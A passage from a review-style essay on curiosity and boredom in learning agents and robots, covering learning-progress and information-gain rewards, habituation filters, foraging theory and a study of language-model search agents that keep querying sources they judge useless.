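The Atari tests again used random photographs, which appeared when the agent chose to do nothing. Learning Progress Monitoring had the best score in four of six comparisons. The photographs lowered its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and made almost no difference in *Ms. Pac-Man*. In *Space Invaders*, the method that scored best without the photographs scored zero when they were added.

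In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Learning Progress Monitoring began to score within 20 million steps, compared with 40 to 50 million for random network distillation. Its bonus gradually faded, then rose sharply when the agent entered a new region. The bonus returned because there was something new to learn, whereas GLANCE, described in the previous section, renews curiosity by resetting part of the agent.

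### Learning the noise floor

Training a model on one observation can make it worse at predicting others. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) therefore starts from a reward for the total fall in error across everything the agent has seen so far. Calculating this directly would mean retesting the model on every past observation at each step, but most of the terms cancel when the rewards are added up. If the error for one observation goes from 1 to 0.6, then 0.3, then 0.2, the falls of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 add up to 0.8, which is the first error minus the last. Each visit therefore contributes the error at the time minus the error at the end of training.

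The agent can't know its final error in advance, so Bhaskara and Wang replace it with the noise floor, which a second network called a critic learns to estimate:

1. The agent's model makes a forecast, and the agent measures the error.
2. The model trains on the observation, and the agent measures its error on that observation again.
3. The critic learns to predict this second error from the agent's location and action.
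4. The bonus is the first error minus the critic's prediction.

With $e_t$ as the first error and $\phi$ as the critic's estimate for state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, the bonus is

$$r_t^{\text{bonus}} = e_t - \phi(s_t,a_t)$$

The derivation assumes that future rewards count as much as present ones and that training lasts long enough for the model to settle. If the critic knew the true noise floor, the coin would give no reward on average, and the learnable source would give a reward of $0.9^n$ after $n$ visits, or 10 in total. The progress reward totals only 1 because it rewards the agent for what it has just learned, not for everything it has left to learn. The floor also includes errors that the model is too simple to remove, so an agent unable to learn Finnish would eventually lose interest in the Finnish radio play.

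Both of Schmidhuber's 1991 rewards fit this formula. Setting the noise floor to zero gives the prediction-error reward. Using the error just after training as the floor gives a reward for one-step improvement.

Bhaskara and Wang compared these rewards in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each of the 450 cells on the left always showed the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels, while each cell on the right showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent started on the random side of the boundary and took 35,000 steps. The table shows its final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs with different random seeds, and the share of its late steps that it spent there:

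| Reward | Final error | Late steps in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| True noise floor, known in advance | 1.736 | 95.3% |
| Curiosity-Critic, neural network | 1.858 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, lookup table | 1.912 | 32.0% |
| Random network distillation, given the location | 2.220 | 52.8% |
| None (random movement) | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| One-step improvement | 2.939 | 32.2% |
| Visit count | 5.588 | 58.7% |
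| Random network distillation, given the pattern | 6.842 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.114 | About 0% |

An agent that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the prediction-error agent learned almost nothing about the left half. Random network distillation failed in the same way when it received the patterns, because the random ones were always new. It did much better when it received only the location.

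One-step improvement did worse than random movement in four of the five runs. A simple case suggests why. Suppose an agent moves its forecast 10% of the way towards each outcome it sees. It forecasts 0.5 for a fair coin, sees heads and moves to 0.55. Its error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, so it receives a reward of 0.0475 although it has learned nothing about the coin. It keeps receiving about 0.05 per toss forever, because the reward measures improvement on the toss the agent has just trained on. Learning Progress Monitoring avoids this by measuring the agent's error on each observation before training on it.

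Curiosity-Critic also uses the error just after training, as the critic's target. If the critic matched that target exactly, the bonus would on average equal the one-step improvement. The version with a neural network brought the error below 3.0 after 13,400 steps, compared with 25,300 for the version with a lookup table and 34,400 for one-step improvement. The critic's advantage over one-step improvement probably comes from averaging over many visits and, for the neural network, over cells in the same row or column.

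Random movement was also unusually effective because the grid had no walls and the agent started next to the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang expect random movement to do far worse in a maze, so the result doesn't show that one-step improvement is generally worse than no bonus.

The poor result for visit counts is harder to explain. Bhaskara and Wang attribute it to time wasted on random cells, but the visit-count agent spent more of its late steps in the learnable half than the agent that moved at random. Perhaps it visited the learnable cells in an order that made its model forget what it had learned about earlier ones. Until researchers test Curiosity-Critic in larger environments, it is unclear how much of this ranking depends on the details of one small grid.

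### Rewarding information gain

An agent can also receive a reward for becoming less uncertain about how its environment works. Suppose it knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, and considers both equally likely. The first toss provides 1 bit of information about which coin it is, and later tosses provide none. If the agent already knows that a coin is fair, the first toss is just as unpredictable, but no toss provides any information about the coin.

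The expected information gain captures this difference. It is the entropy of the agent's overall forecast minus the average entropy of the forecasts it would make if it knew which hypothesis was true:

$$\text{expected gain} = H\big[\text{average forecast}\big] - \text{average } H\big[\text{forecast under each hypothesis}\big]$$

For the coin with two identical sides, this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. For the fair coin, it is 1 − 1 = 0. An agent's initial uncertainty also limits the total it can expect to gain. If it starts with eight equally likely hypotheses, that total is at most 3 bits.

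The proof by Caron and colleagues that this bonus fades to zero assumes that the agent's initial beliefs don't rule out the truth. In practice, updating beliefs about a large neural network after every observation takes a lot of computation. A less demanding method is to train several models and reward the agent where their forecasts differ. Ideally, the models' forecasts for the fair coin all converge, so the bonus fades even though none of the models can predict the next toss. Jarrett and colleagues warn that the forecasts often converge too early, which would end the bonus before the agent had finished learning.

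Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter took the idea to its theoretical limit in 2013 with a knowledge-seeking agent, whose only goal is to gain information. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could describe, including random ones, and gives more weight to simpler programs. They proved that it doesn't treat noise as information, so it doesn't get stuck at a noisy TV, and that it learns to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids traps from which it could never learn anything more. No real computer could run the full agent.

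Information gain isn't the best reward for every purpose. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues) compared six rewards in many simulated environments. Information gain was usually best for finding every state and building an accurate model, while novelty was best for visiting states evenly. Visiting states evenly matters if the environment can change, because an agent that stops exploring once it has learned everything will miss any later changes.

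### Slow estimates

To track its progress, an agent has to detect a small fall in error among random changes. After 14 visits, the learnable source gives a reward of 0.023 per visit. With the 70% coin, the agent would have to compare two sets of about 130 tosses each for the typical chance difference between their average errors to be that small. In 130 visits, it could have learned practically everything about the learnable source.

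An agent may also learn nothing from some sources at first. Suppose the error stays at 1 for 50 visits and falls by 10% on each visit after that. For those first 50 visits, the progress reward is no higher than it would be for static, so the agent has no incentive to stay. A critic can similarly mistake part of what the agent has yet to learn for noise. This happened temporarily in the grid, where the critic's estimate for the learnable cells rose during the first 500 steps or so because the model was still making large errors there.

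A bonus for information gain can also fade slowly. The rate that Caron and colleagues derive depends on how many quantities describe the agent's situation and how smoothly outcomes vary with them. In a fairly simple case with two such quantities, reducing the bonus to a tenth could take 10,000 times as much data, whereas a count bonus would take 100 times as many visits to shrink that much.

### Forgetting as a source of reward

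Suppose a small network can learn either of two sources but not both, and learning one raises its error on the other from 0 to 0.5. Each time the agent switches sources, it can reduce the error from 0.5 to 0 again. A progress reward gives it 0.5 for every switch, so it can keep collecting reward indefinitely without knowing any more than it did after the first visit.

Bhaskara and Wang's total over the agent's history subtracts what the model forgets, but it also counts each return as a new observation to improve on, so in this example it would still give an average of 0.25 per visit. Their practical bonus doesn't subtract forgetting, and with a noise floor of zero it would give the full 0.5. An agent that remembered both sources would no longer get this reward, but that requires a better memory rather than a different bonus.

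### Endless things to learn

In an example from Schmidhuber (2010), the agent only has to learn the simple policy of opening the next unopened red box. If the supply of boxes never ends and each contains a pattern as learnable as the source above, the agent can get a total bonus of only 1 from each box, but an unlimited total from all of them.

The agent might not learn much about any of the boxes either. The first look at a pattern gives a reward of 0.1 and the second gives 0.09, so if opening a new box takes no extra time, the agent gets the most reward by looking at each pattern only once, which would leave 90% of it unlearned.

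A progress reward also doesn't depend on whether the knowledge is useful. In the telephone book that researchers used to bore people, each number always belongs to the same name, so an agent rewarded for predicting the number from the name could make progress on every entry.

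## Habituation and boredom built into robots and artificial agents

Schmidhuber's agents need no separate mechanism for boredom, but other researchers have given robots and agents a mechanism that weakens their response to whatever they have already encountered. Some modelled this mechanism on habituation in animals and others on boredom in people.

### A filter for familiar readings

Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro, in *Detecting Novel Features of an Environment Using Habituation*, describe a novelty filter for a mobile robot with 16 sonar sensors. The filter is built on a self-organising map, a grid of units that sorts readings by similarity. Each of its 100 units stores a typical pattern of sonar readings. Every 10 cm, the robot takes a reading and the filter processes it:

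1. The filter finds the unit whose stored pattern is closest to the reading.
2. The strength of that unit's connection to a single output becomes the reading's novelty value. Every connection starts at 1.
3. The filter weakens this connection, and weakens those of the unit's eight neighbours more slowly.
4. It moves the stored patterns of all nine units a quarter of the way towards the new reading.

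The strength $y$ of a connection follows an equation that James Stanley proposed in 1976 as a model of habituation:

$$\tau \frac{dy}{dt} = \alpha\,(y_0 - y) - S$$

Here $y_0$ is the original strength and $S$ is the stimulus, which is 1 when the unit matches a reading. The stimulus pulls the strength down, while the term with $\alpha$ pulls it back towards its original value. A larger $\tau$ makes both changes slower. (One of the paper's captions has this the wrong way round.)

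Marsland and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.05, so under a constant stimulus the strength settles at 1 − 1/1.05, or about 0.05. With their $\tau$ of 3.33, the best-matching unit's strength falls to about 0.74 after one reading, 0.24 after five and 0.09 after ten. The neighbouring units have a $\tau$ of 14.3, so their strength is still 0.50 after ten readings.

The researchers tested the filter while the robot followed the wall along 10 metres of a university corridor. Everything was novel at first, but the filter's response to plain wall soon faded. Its response to doorways took longer to fade because the robot passed them less often and sensed them from many angles. The filter's total response above its resting level was 9.17 on the first run. After three learning runs, it was 0.30 on a test run with learning switched off.

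They then opened a door and put a cardboard box in the doorway, which kept the robot from driving through but didn't show up on the sonar. The novelty value rose to 0.65 at the doorway, and nothing else in the corridor stood out. After two more learning runs, the open door caused almost no response either.

The filter also responded weakly in a second, similar corridor, where its total response was 3.38, compared with 27.09 for a filter trained in a large open area. It can therefore treat new places as familiar if they resemble old ones. However, the map has a fixed number of units, and Marsland and colleagues warn that once the map fills up, the filter may classify new things as familiar.

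### What recovery adds and costs

In the corridor test, a weakened connection stayed weak until its unit matched again, so even something that happened once a week would eventually become familiar. In *A Real-Time Novelty Detector For A Mobile Robot*, the same researchers let each connection recover whenever its unit and neighbouring units don't match the reading. The stimulus is then zero and $\tau$ is 100, so recovery is slow. They estimate that a fully habituated connection needs about 280 readings, or 28 metres of travel, to recover, which by the equation returns its strength to 0.95.

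Recovery keeps rare events novel, which is useful if people sometimes walk past the robot while it is learning. But it can also make unchanged things novel again. After the robot had learned the first corridor, the researchers trained it in the second and tested it in the first after each run. A previously familiar crack in the wall and shallow doorway became steadily more novel. A robot that inspects buildings for changes would raise false alarms about such features.

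Recovery also affects how the filter would respond to pure randomness. Suppose random readings activated all 100 units equally often, so that each unit matched about once in 100 readings. Without recovery, every connection would weaken in time and the response would fade, even though no reading repeated exactly. With recovery, each connection would regain much of its strength between matches. If each match has a stimulus of 1, the average response would settle at a little over half of its original strength.

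Stanley's equation also leaves out the faster habituation that mealworm pupae showed after repeated rounds. In this model, a connection that has fully recovered weakens at the same rate as before.

The filter had no influence on where the robot went, but in *Novelty Detection for Robot Neotaxis* it steered the robot. A small robot with four light sensors turned towards the most novel light if its novelty exceeded a "boredom threshold" of 0.4. It turned to a constant light, then a slowly flashing one, then a faster one. When the researchers switched off the constant light, the robot turned back towards the darkness if recovery was on, and didn't respond if it was off.

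The robot also turned towards a familiar light if a different sensor picked it up, because each sensor had its own filter. To correct this, the researchers made the robot rotate and pause in four directions whenever it found something new, so that all four filters could habituate to it.

### Boredom as a second forecaster

In *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019) treat boredom as devaluation, in which an outcome loses value as the agent comes to expect it. Their agent has two predictive models. The forward model predicts the next state from the current state and the chosen action. The meta-model predicts it from the current state alone, so it learns what usually happens given the agent's habits.

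The researchers compare this to a child throwing a ball for a dog. As the dog gets better at anticipating the usual throws, the child has to invent new ones to keep the game interesting.

If $P$ is the forward model's forecast and $Q$ is the meta-model's, the gap between them is

$$L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(s'\,|\,s,a)\,\|\,Q(s'\,|\,s)\big]$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. Training the meta-model shrinks this gap, which is the boredom part of the algorithm. The curiosity part rewards the agent for how much the gap shrinks:

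$$r = L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}$$

Suppose a machine has one button that turns on a red light and another that turns on a blue light. If the agent has pressed both equally often, the meta-model gives each colour a 50% chance and the gap is 1 bit for either button. The agent then presses the red button until the meta-model gives red a 90% chance. The gap for red falls to 0.15 bits, so the agent has received 0.85 bits of reward. But the gap for blue has risen to 3.3 bits, which makes blue the more rewarding button to press next.

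An outcome can therefore become interesting again when the agent changes its habits. This may also be a flaw, because the agent could keep collecting reward by alternating between the buttons long after it had learned what they do. Yu and colleagues trained their models on stored experience as well as recent steps, which would weaken this effect.

A coin toss that doesn't depend on the agent's action should not hold the agent's interest, because once both models have learned the odds, their forecasts match and the gap between them is zero. But the researchers tested the algorithm only in a world without randomness, so there is no evidence of how well it handles a noisy TV.

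In the test, the agent moved around a square that contained one point that pulled it in and several that pushed it away. It explored for 30,000 steps and then spent another 30,000 training its forward model on what it had collected. The researchers ran each version 128 times and measured the forward model's error on data spread evenly over the possible states and actions:

| Version | Final error |
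|---|---|
| Forward model trained on evenly spread data | 0.84% |
| Full algorithm | 1.24% |
| No meta-model, rewarded for the forward model's learning progress | 1.29% |
| Rewards copied from the full algorithm's runs | 1.30% |
| Random rewards with an average of zero | 1.63% |
| Random movement | 22.15% |

Removing the meta-model raised the error from 1.24% to 1.29%. The difference is statistically reliable but very small, and both versions explored about the same share of the square. The version without a meta-model received a progress reward, so it could also lose interest in what it had learned. The result therefore doesn't show how boredom compares with a prediction-error bonus.

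The version with copied rewards raises more doubt about what the test measured. At each step, it received a reward drawn at random from those the full algorithm had received at the same step of its own runs, regardless of what the agent had just done. It also lacked the part that estimates future rewards, yet it did almost as well as the full algorithm. The random mover did badly because the attracting point trapped it, so perhaps almost any persistent movement was enough to do well on this test.

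Yu and colleagues call boredom "homeostatic" because it can be satisfied, and curiosity "heterostatic" because it pushes the agent away from what it knows. These labels aren't used consistently. The homeostatic term in Magrans de Abril and Kanai's *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning* (2018) attracts the agent to familiar situations, which is nearly the opposite of boredom.

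### Boredom that extends exploration

An agent can also stop exploring too early because a place it already knows looks like the best one to visit. *Temporal Abstractions-Augmented Temporally Contrastive Learning* (Erraqabi, Machado and colleagues, 2022) uses a boredom term to prevent this.

The agent learns a two-dimensional map that gives each place a position. Training pulls places that are a few steps apart closer together on the map and pushes other places further apart. The agent also learns eight skills, each moving it in a particular direction across the map. A higher-level policy chooses a sequence of skills and receives a reward equal to the straight-line distance on the map between the sequence's start and end.

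The boredom term is the length on the map of the routes that the agent takes while using its skills:

$$B = \text{average of} \sum_{k=0}^{c-1} \lVert \phi(s_k) - \phi(s_{k+1}) \rVert$$

Here $\phi(s_k)$ is the agent's position on the map after $k$ steps of a skill that lasts $c$ steps. Training reduces $B$, so the routes the agent uses most become shorter on the map, and following them earns less reward.

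Without this term, the agent in a U-shaped maze stopped exploring at the end of the first corridor. In a four-room maze it stopped after the second room, and in a T-shaped maze it explored only one of the two branches. Erraqabi and colleagues explain that this happened because the map placed the unexplored areas closer to the start than the furthest place the agent knew.

For example, the end of the first corridor might be 10 units from the start on the map, and the stretch around the corner only 8. The agent would earn more by going back to the end of the corridor. If repeated trips shrank the corridor to 5 units while the next stretch stayed at about 8, the agent would earn more by turning the corner. With the boredom term, the agent explored all three mazes.

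The researchers show this with pictures of the learned maps and don't report how often agents failed without the term. Some of the improvement in exploration may come from a better map rather than from lower rewards for familiar routes. Even when the agent could start anywhere, which made exploration easy, maps learned without the term misjudged how far it had to walk around the walls to get from one place to another.

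### A penalty for familiar postures

Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, compared four sources of reward in a crab-like Lego robot with two motors. Each ran five times for about half an hour:

- The novelty reward used Stanley's equation with recovery, so a posture became less rewarding as the robot repeated it and more rewarding during its absence.
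- The interest reward was highest for moderately novel postures and negative for very familiar ones.
- The competence reward lasted while the robot was still learning to predict its own rewards in a situation. After that, the robot received a penalty for staying with it.
- The fourth reward was random.

All three motivated versions of the robot repeated cycles of movement more consistently than the random version. When motivated by novelty or interest, the robot used a cycle briefly and came back to it up to three times. When motivated by competence, it repeated a cycle for longer but tended to do so only once. This fits the design, because competence doesn't decay while the robot does something else.

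The penalty was essential to the interest reward. When Merrick removed it, the robot never moved. Its interest in its starting posture fell to a very small positive number, but it valued everything untried at exactly zero, so it always rated staying still slightly higher. Many other agents avoid this problem by occasionally acting at random, but Merrick had deliberately left out random actions.

None of the versions learned to walk. The robot mostly held one motor still and moved the other back and forth. An earlier, simpler robot with a single motor had learned to walk with a variant of the competence reward that also penalised holding the same posture. With that variant, the crab explored so much that its behaviour was very unstable early on.

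Merrick also found that novelty worked about as well as interest despite noisy sensors, and suggested that random readings don't recur consistently enough to reinforce any action. This explanation is reasonable for sensor noise, which the robot can't produce at will, but it wouldn't apply to a television that the robot could switch to a random channel at any time.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What declines | Does it recover? | What happens next |
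|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor filter | Response to similar readings | Only in the later version, over about 280 readings | The robot keeps following the wall |
| Light-seeking robot | Response to similar light patterns | If recovery is switched on | It turns to the most novel light above the threshold |
| Two forecasters | Gap between the forecasts | When the agent changes its habits | It chooses actions whose outcomes will lose value fastest |
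| Boredom term | Length of familiar routes on the map | Possibly, once the agent stops using them | It chooses skills that take it further |
| Merrick's novelty and interest | Value of repeated postures | Yes, with time away | The robot changes posture and may return |
| Merrick's competence | Reward for what the robot has mastered | Not through time away | It moves on to something else |

The corridor filter is closest to habituation, since it only weakens a response. The light-seeking robot and Merrick's novelty reward are more like stimulus satiation, because the robot leaves one stimulus for another and can regain interest in the first. None of these designs includes satiation of the drive. Even when everything around the robot is familiar, nothing reduces how strongly it would respond to something new.

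### Does anything correspond to unpleasantness?

The corridor filter outputs only a small number for a familiar reading. Yu and colleagues' agent receives almost no reward from outcomes it fully expects, and the length of a route on Erraqabi and colleagues' map can fall to zero but not below it. In these designs, boredom removes an attraction. Yu and colleagues claim only that their model captures how boredom redirects behaviour.

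Merrick's aversion to familiarity comes closer to boredom, because it can drive the robot out of a posture even when the robot has not found a better one. Some researchers thought monotony drove Butler and Harlow's monkeys to the window in a similar way. But the penalty applies to one posture at a time, so the robot can always escape it by moving, whereas a bored person may find no way out. A closer imitation would track how much the robot was learning from its surroundings as a whole and penalise it for learning too little, even when no available action would help.

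The negative sign also depends partly on an arbitrary choice of where to put zero on the reward scale. If Merrick had added the same large enough amount to every reward and raised the starting values of untried actions to match, the robot would have made the same choices without ever receiving a negative reward. Its behaviour depends on the value of familiar postures relative to untried ones, so the penalty alone is not evidence that the robot finds familiarity unpleasant.

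## When to leave an uninformative source

An agent may lose interest in a source gradually, but it still has to decide when to leave. An agent that leaves as soon as its learning slows will abandon most sources half understood, but one that stays until nothing is left to learn will spend much of its time on trivial details. Boredom may be how people and other animals decide this, and biologists have a theory of how to decide it well.

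### The marginal value theorem

Food often grows in patches, such as berry bushes, with nothing to eat in between. In 1976, Eric Charnov worked out when a foraging animal should leave one patch for another. An animal picks berries quickly at first and then more slowly as the bush empties. By Charnov's marginal value theorem, it gets the most food per hour if it leaves when its current rate of intake falls to the average rate for the whole habitat, counting the time spent travelling between patches.

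The theorem also applies to information, with improvements in prediction in place of berries. The current rate is then the information yield. Suppose all sources are alike, $G(t)$ is the total improvement after time $t$ at a source, and the journey to the next source takes time $T$. The best time to leave satisfies

$$G'(t) = \frac{G(t)}{t+T}$$

The left side is the yield at the moment of leaving, and the right side is the average yield over a whole cycle of travelling and learning.

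For example, the learnable source in earlier sections had an error that started at 1 and fell by 10% with each visit. Suppose the agent takes one look per minute, and the world is full of such sources. After $n$ looks, it has removed $1-0.9^n$ of the error, so its average yield is $(1-0.9^n)/(n+T)$ per minute. The best time to stay depends on the journey:

| Journey to the next source | Best time to stay | Error left unlearned | Average yield per minute |
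|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 minute | 90% | 0.100 |
| 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 43% | 0.044 |
| 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 21% | 0.023 |
| 50 minutes | 20 minutes | 12% | 0.013 |

With a five-minute journey, the eighth look removes 0.048 of the error. The ninth would remove only 0.043, which is less than the average of 0.044, so the agent should leave after eight looks. A longer journey lowers the average, so the agent should keep looking until the yield falls further.

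Worse alternatives have the same effect. Suppose each journey takes five minutes but only one source in four is learnable, and the agent recognises the others on arrival. It then travels an average of 20 minutes to reach each learnable source, so it should stay for 15 minutes instead of eight. If boredom followed the theorem, the same source would become boring sooner in a rich environment than in a poor one.

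The theorem assumes that returns diminish, so it doesn't suit a source like the earlier one whose error stays the same for the first 50 visits. It also doesn't model where the patches are, as Nolting, Hinkelman and Brassil note in *A Spatially Explicit Analogue of Charnov's Marginal Value Theorem*. An animal also has to estimate the habitat's average from its own experience, which may be out of date.

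### Effort and boredom as opportunity costs

An opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that someone gives up. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) proposed in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* that mental effort feels unpleasant because of the brain's estimates of costs and benefits, including opportunity costs. They offered this as an alternative to the idea that mental work uses up a physical resource.

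Researchers have most often suggested that the resource is blood sugar. But Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, point out that vision is among the brain's largest uses of glucose. If using glucose caused fatigue, recognising faces should be more tiring than multi-digit arithmetic.

*Feeling the force* illustrates the opportunity-cost account with daydreaming, which is immediately rewarding and always available. A demanding task leaves less room for daydreaming than an easy one, so it has a higher opportunity cost and feels more effortful. If the reward for the task is fixed, the balance of costs and rewards gets worse the longer the task lasts, so people should put in less effort over time, even if they are still capable of doing the task.

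On this account, a task should also feel more boring when something better is available. In Geana and colleagues' third experiment, students found gambling more boring if they expected an interesting video afterwards.

Other experiments give the account less support. In one, paying people more for an alternative task changed neither their ratings of the main task nor how they did it. In two others, making the alternative more enjoyable affected how much effort and boredom people reported, but not their speed or accuracy. People may therefore feel an opportunity cost without acting on it.

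*An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* treats opportunity cost as only one of several limits on sustained effort. Others include the energy a task takes, bottlenecks in the brain's information processing, and a gradual weakening of its control systems with use. *The economics of cognitive effort* (2013) warns that some of Kurzban and colleagues' predictions may be untestable without methods from behavioural economics. Dal Mas and Wittmann used one such method when they measured the cost of boredom with rising song prices.

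A prisoner in a bare cell has few alternatives, so his opportunity cost should be low, yet most people would expect him to be bored. Daydreaming is one alternative he still has. He might also compare his situation with what he used to be able to do, but then boredom would depend on remembered alternatives as well as real ones.

### Boredom as the value of looking elsewhere

Agrawal and colleagues argue that a complete opportunity-cost theory has to specify which alternatives count and why their value grows with time. In their model, fatigue and boredom both reflect the value of giving up some immediate reward to make better choices later, but the two favour different activities.

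Boredom reflects the value of exploring the outside world, while fatigue reflects the value of processing what the agent already knows. The brain may do this processing partly through replay, in which cells in the hippocampus repeat activity patterns from earlier experience. A difficult new task should therefore be tiring, because the person still has a lot to work out, and an easy, repetitive one should be boring.

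The model values each action by adding what it is expected to pay and what it could teach:

$$Q_{\text{VOI}} = Q + \text{VOI}$$

The agent is bored when the sum of expected reward ($Q$) and value of information (VOI) is higher for an alternative than for its current task. VOI is how much the agent's future rewards should improve because of what it learns.

Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a choice between two options. The steady one always pays 1. The changing one starts at 0 and then rises or falls by 1 at every step, with equal probability, whether or not the agent chooses it. Its expected payoff is always 0 if the agent doesn't look, so checking it costs an average of 1. But the longer the agent stays with the steady option, the further the other may have moved. If the agent checks once and then sticks with whichever option looks better, the average benefits are:

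| Steps since the start | Chance that the changing option now pays more than 1 | Average gain per later choice | Later choices needed to make checking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.25 | 5 |
| 4 | 31% | 0.44 | 3 |
| 16 | 40% | 1.17 | 1 |

Leaving the steady option becomes more attractive even though its reward has not changed. Checking the alternatives is also more valuable to an agent with many choices ahead. In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people likewise explored more in longer games.

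This could explain why students became more bored during games in which they saw every answer in advance, since the value of trying something else might have risen. But the other games in that experiment followed fixed rules, so the explanation works only if the students reacted as though their alternatives were changing, as they often do in everyday life.

The model has more trouble explaining why students found these games more boring than games with random numbers. The random games gave fewer points and offered just as little to learn, so they should have had a lower total value. Agrawal and colleagues could reply that students in the random games still hoped to find a pattern.

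The distinction between fatigue and boredom is also uncertain. Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment by Milyavskaya and colleagues in which a task meant to bore people raised their fatigue ratings more than a task meant to require effort. They suggest that the rating scale, which ran from "fatigued" to "energized", may have confused people, or that mind-wandering during the boring task tired them.

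In an experiment by Blain and colleagues, people did memory tasks for several hours. Those with the harder version became more impulsive when choosing between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to fatigue rather than boredom, because boredom should have affected people with the easier version more. But depleting a limited resource could produce the same result. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether fatigue tracks the value of replay, and suggest disrupting replay to see whether people's fatigue and wish to rest change.

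### Switching between information and reward

Adding the value of information to expected reward assumes that information is useful because it leads to more reward. Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, instead treat information and reward as separate goals of equal importance. Their agent has one policy for seeking each, and it switches between them by comparing what it received on the previous step:

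1. It measures the reward, $R$.
2. It measures the value of the information, $E$, by how much the observation changed its memory.
3. It subtracts a boredom threshold, $\eta$, from $E$.
4. If $R$ is at least as large as the result, it seeks reward next. Otherwise, it seeks information.

The threshold stops the agent from pursuing tiny amounts of information forever. Suppose the learnable source provides information worth 0.1 on the first visit and 10% less on each later visit. With a threshold of 0.02 and no reward, the agent switches to seeking reward after 17 visits. With the same threshold and a reward of 0.03 per visit, it switches after eight visits. With a threshold of only 0.001 and no reward, it switches after 45 visits.

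These numbers depend heavily on a threshold the designer has to choose. Peterson and Verstynen admit that they can't derive the best value for a given environment, and they suspect that animals adjust it. Under the marginal value theorem, when an agent should leave depends on the average yield elsewhere, so the threshold could be based on that average. With a fixed threshold, the agent would stay at a source too long in a rich environment and leave too soon in a poor one.

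The threshold doesn't solve every problem with noise either. Take the earlier agent that always moves its forecast 10% of the way towards the latest toss of a fair coin. Its forecast changes by an average of 0.05 per toss, so with a threshold of 0.02 and no reward, the agent would usually keep watching. It would stop only after a lopsided run of tosses, such as ten heads in a row from a forecast of 50%, and it wouldn't have learned the odds. Peterson and Verstynen exclude such agents by assuming that learning from the same observation eventually settles. Their simulations used a measure of information gain that meets this condition for a coin.

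In those simulations, the rule collected about as much reward as standard methods on most tasks, and sometimes slightly more. It did much better than they did when the best of ten options got worse for the first 20 steps before recovering. Agents that explored mainly for reward did little better than chance, while the curious agent kept investigating that option. Peterson and Verstynen concede that they replaced the original problem with an easier one, since their agent doesn't explore to maximise reward. The results don't establish that animals use the rule.

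### Language-model agents that keep searching

Peterson and Verstynen's agent leaves automatically when its measure of information falls below the threshold. Other agents may correctly judge a source uninformative but not leave it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested this with large language model agents that could use a search tool to answer questions requiring two facts.

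Each question had its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts needed to answer it. An agent could take up to eight actions, including its final answer. To make the source fail, the researchers replaced the search results with paragraphs about other questions. In some runs the source failed throughout, and in others it recovered after one to three of these replaced results, so leaving immediately wasn't always right.

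The study tested seven agents. Four used openly available models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of adjustable parameters. Two used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The seventh was Search-R1, which its developers had trained with reinforcement learning to search.

At each decision, the researchers asked the model whether the latest result was useful, but only in a copy of the conversation, so the question could not influence the agent. The researchers had not saved most of Claude Sonnet 5's judgments, but the other six agents called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions, and otherwise mostly searched until they ran out of actions.

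The exceptions were Search-R1, which answered on 18%, and Claude Sonnet 5, which still ran out of actions on 45% of the questions where a separate run had judged five results in a row useless. Search-R1's judgments are hard to interpret because it also judged 89% of genuine results useless.

Giving up would often have helped, because a model may be able to answer from its training. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated five results in a row useless. It answered only one of these questions on its own, but when the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

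Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where answering was the better choice by its own estimates. This suggests that the agents did not keep searching simply because they expected it to help.

### Leaving because of the evidence or the clock

If a source fails from the start, the number of useless results grows with every search. An agent that answers on its sixth action regardless of what it finds will therefore seem to be responding to those results. Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of useless results from the effect of the step number with a time-matched contrast, comparing decisions at the same step in two kinds of run.

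The contrast compares two kinds of case. In the first, the agent has judged every result so far useless. In the second, it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful, so its current streak of useless results is shorter. The contrast is the probability of answering in the first kind minus the probability in the second. It is zero for an agent that decides by elapsed time alone and positive for one that leaves because of the streak. A negative value means that the agent is more likely to answer if it has found something useful.

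| Model | No help | Told the budget | Shown the running count | Told the rule | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | Not tested | +0.08 | +0.33 |

A negative contrast can be reasonable, since a useful result helps an agent answer. But in a separate analysis of the three smallest models, each further useless judgment also made them less likely to answer, by one or two percentage points.

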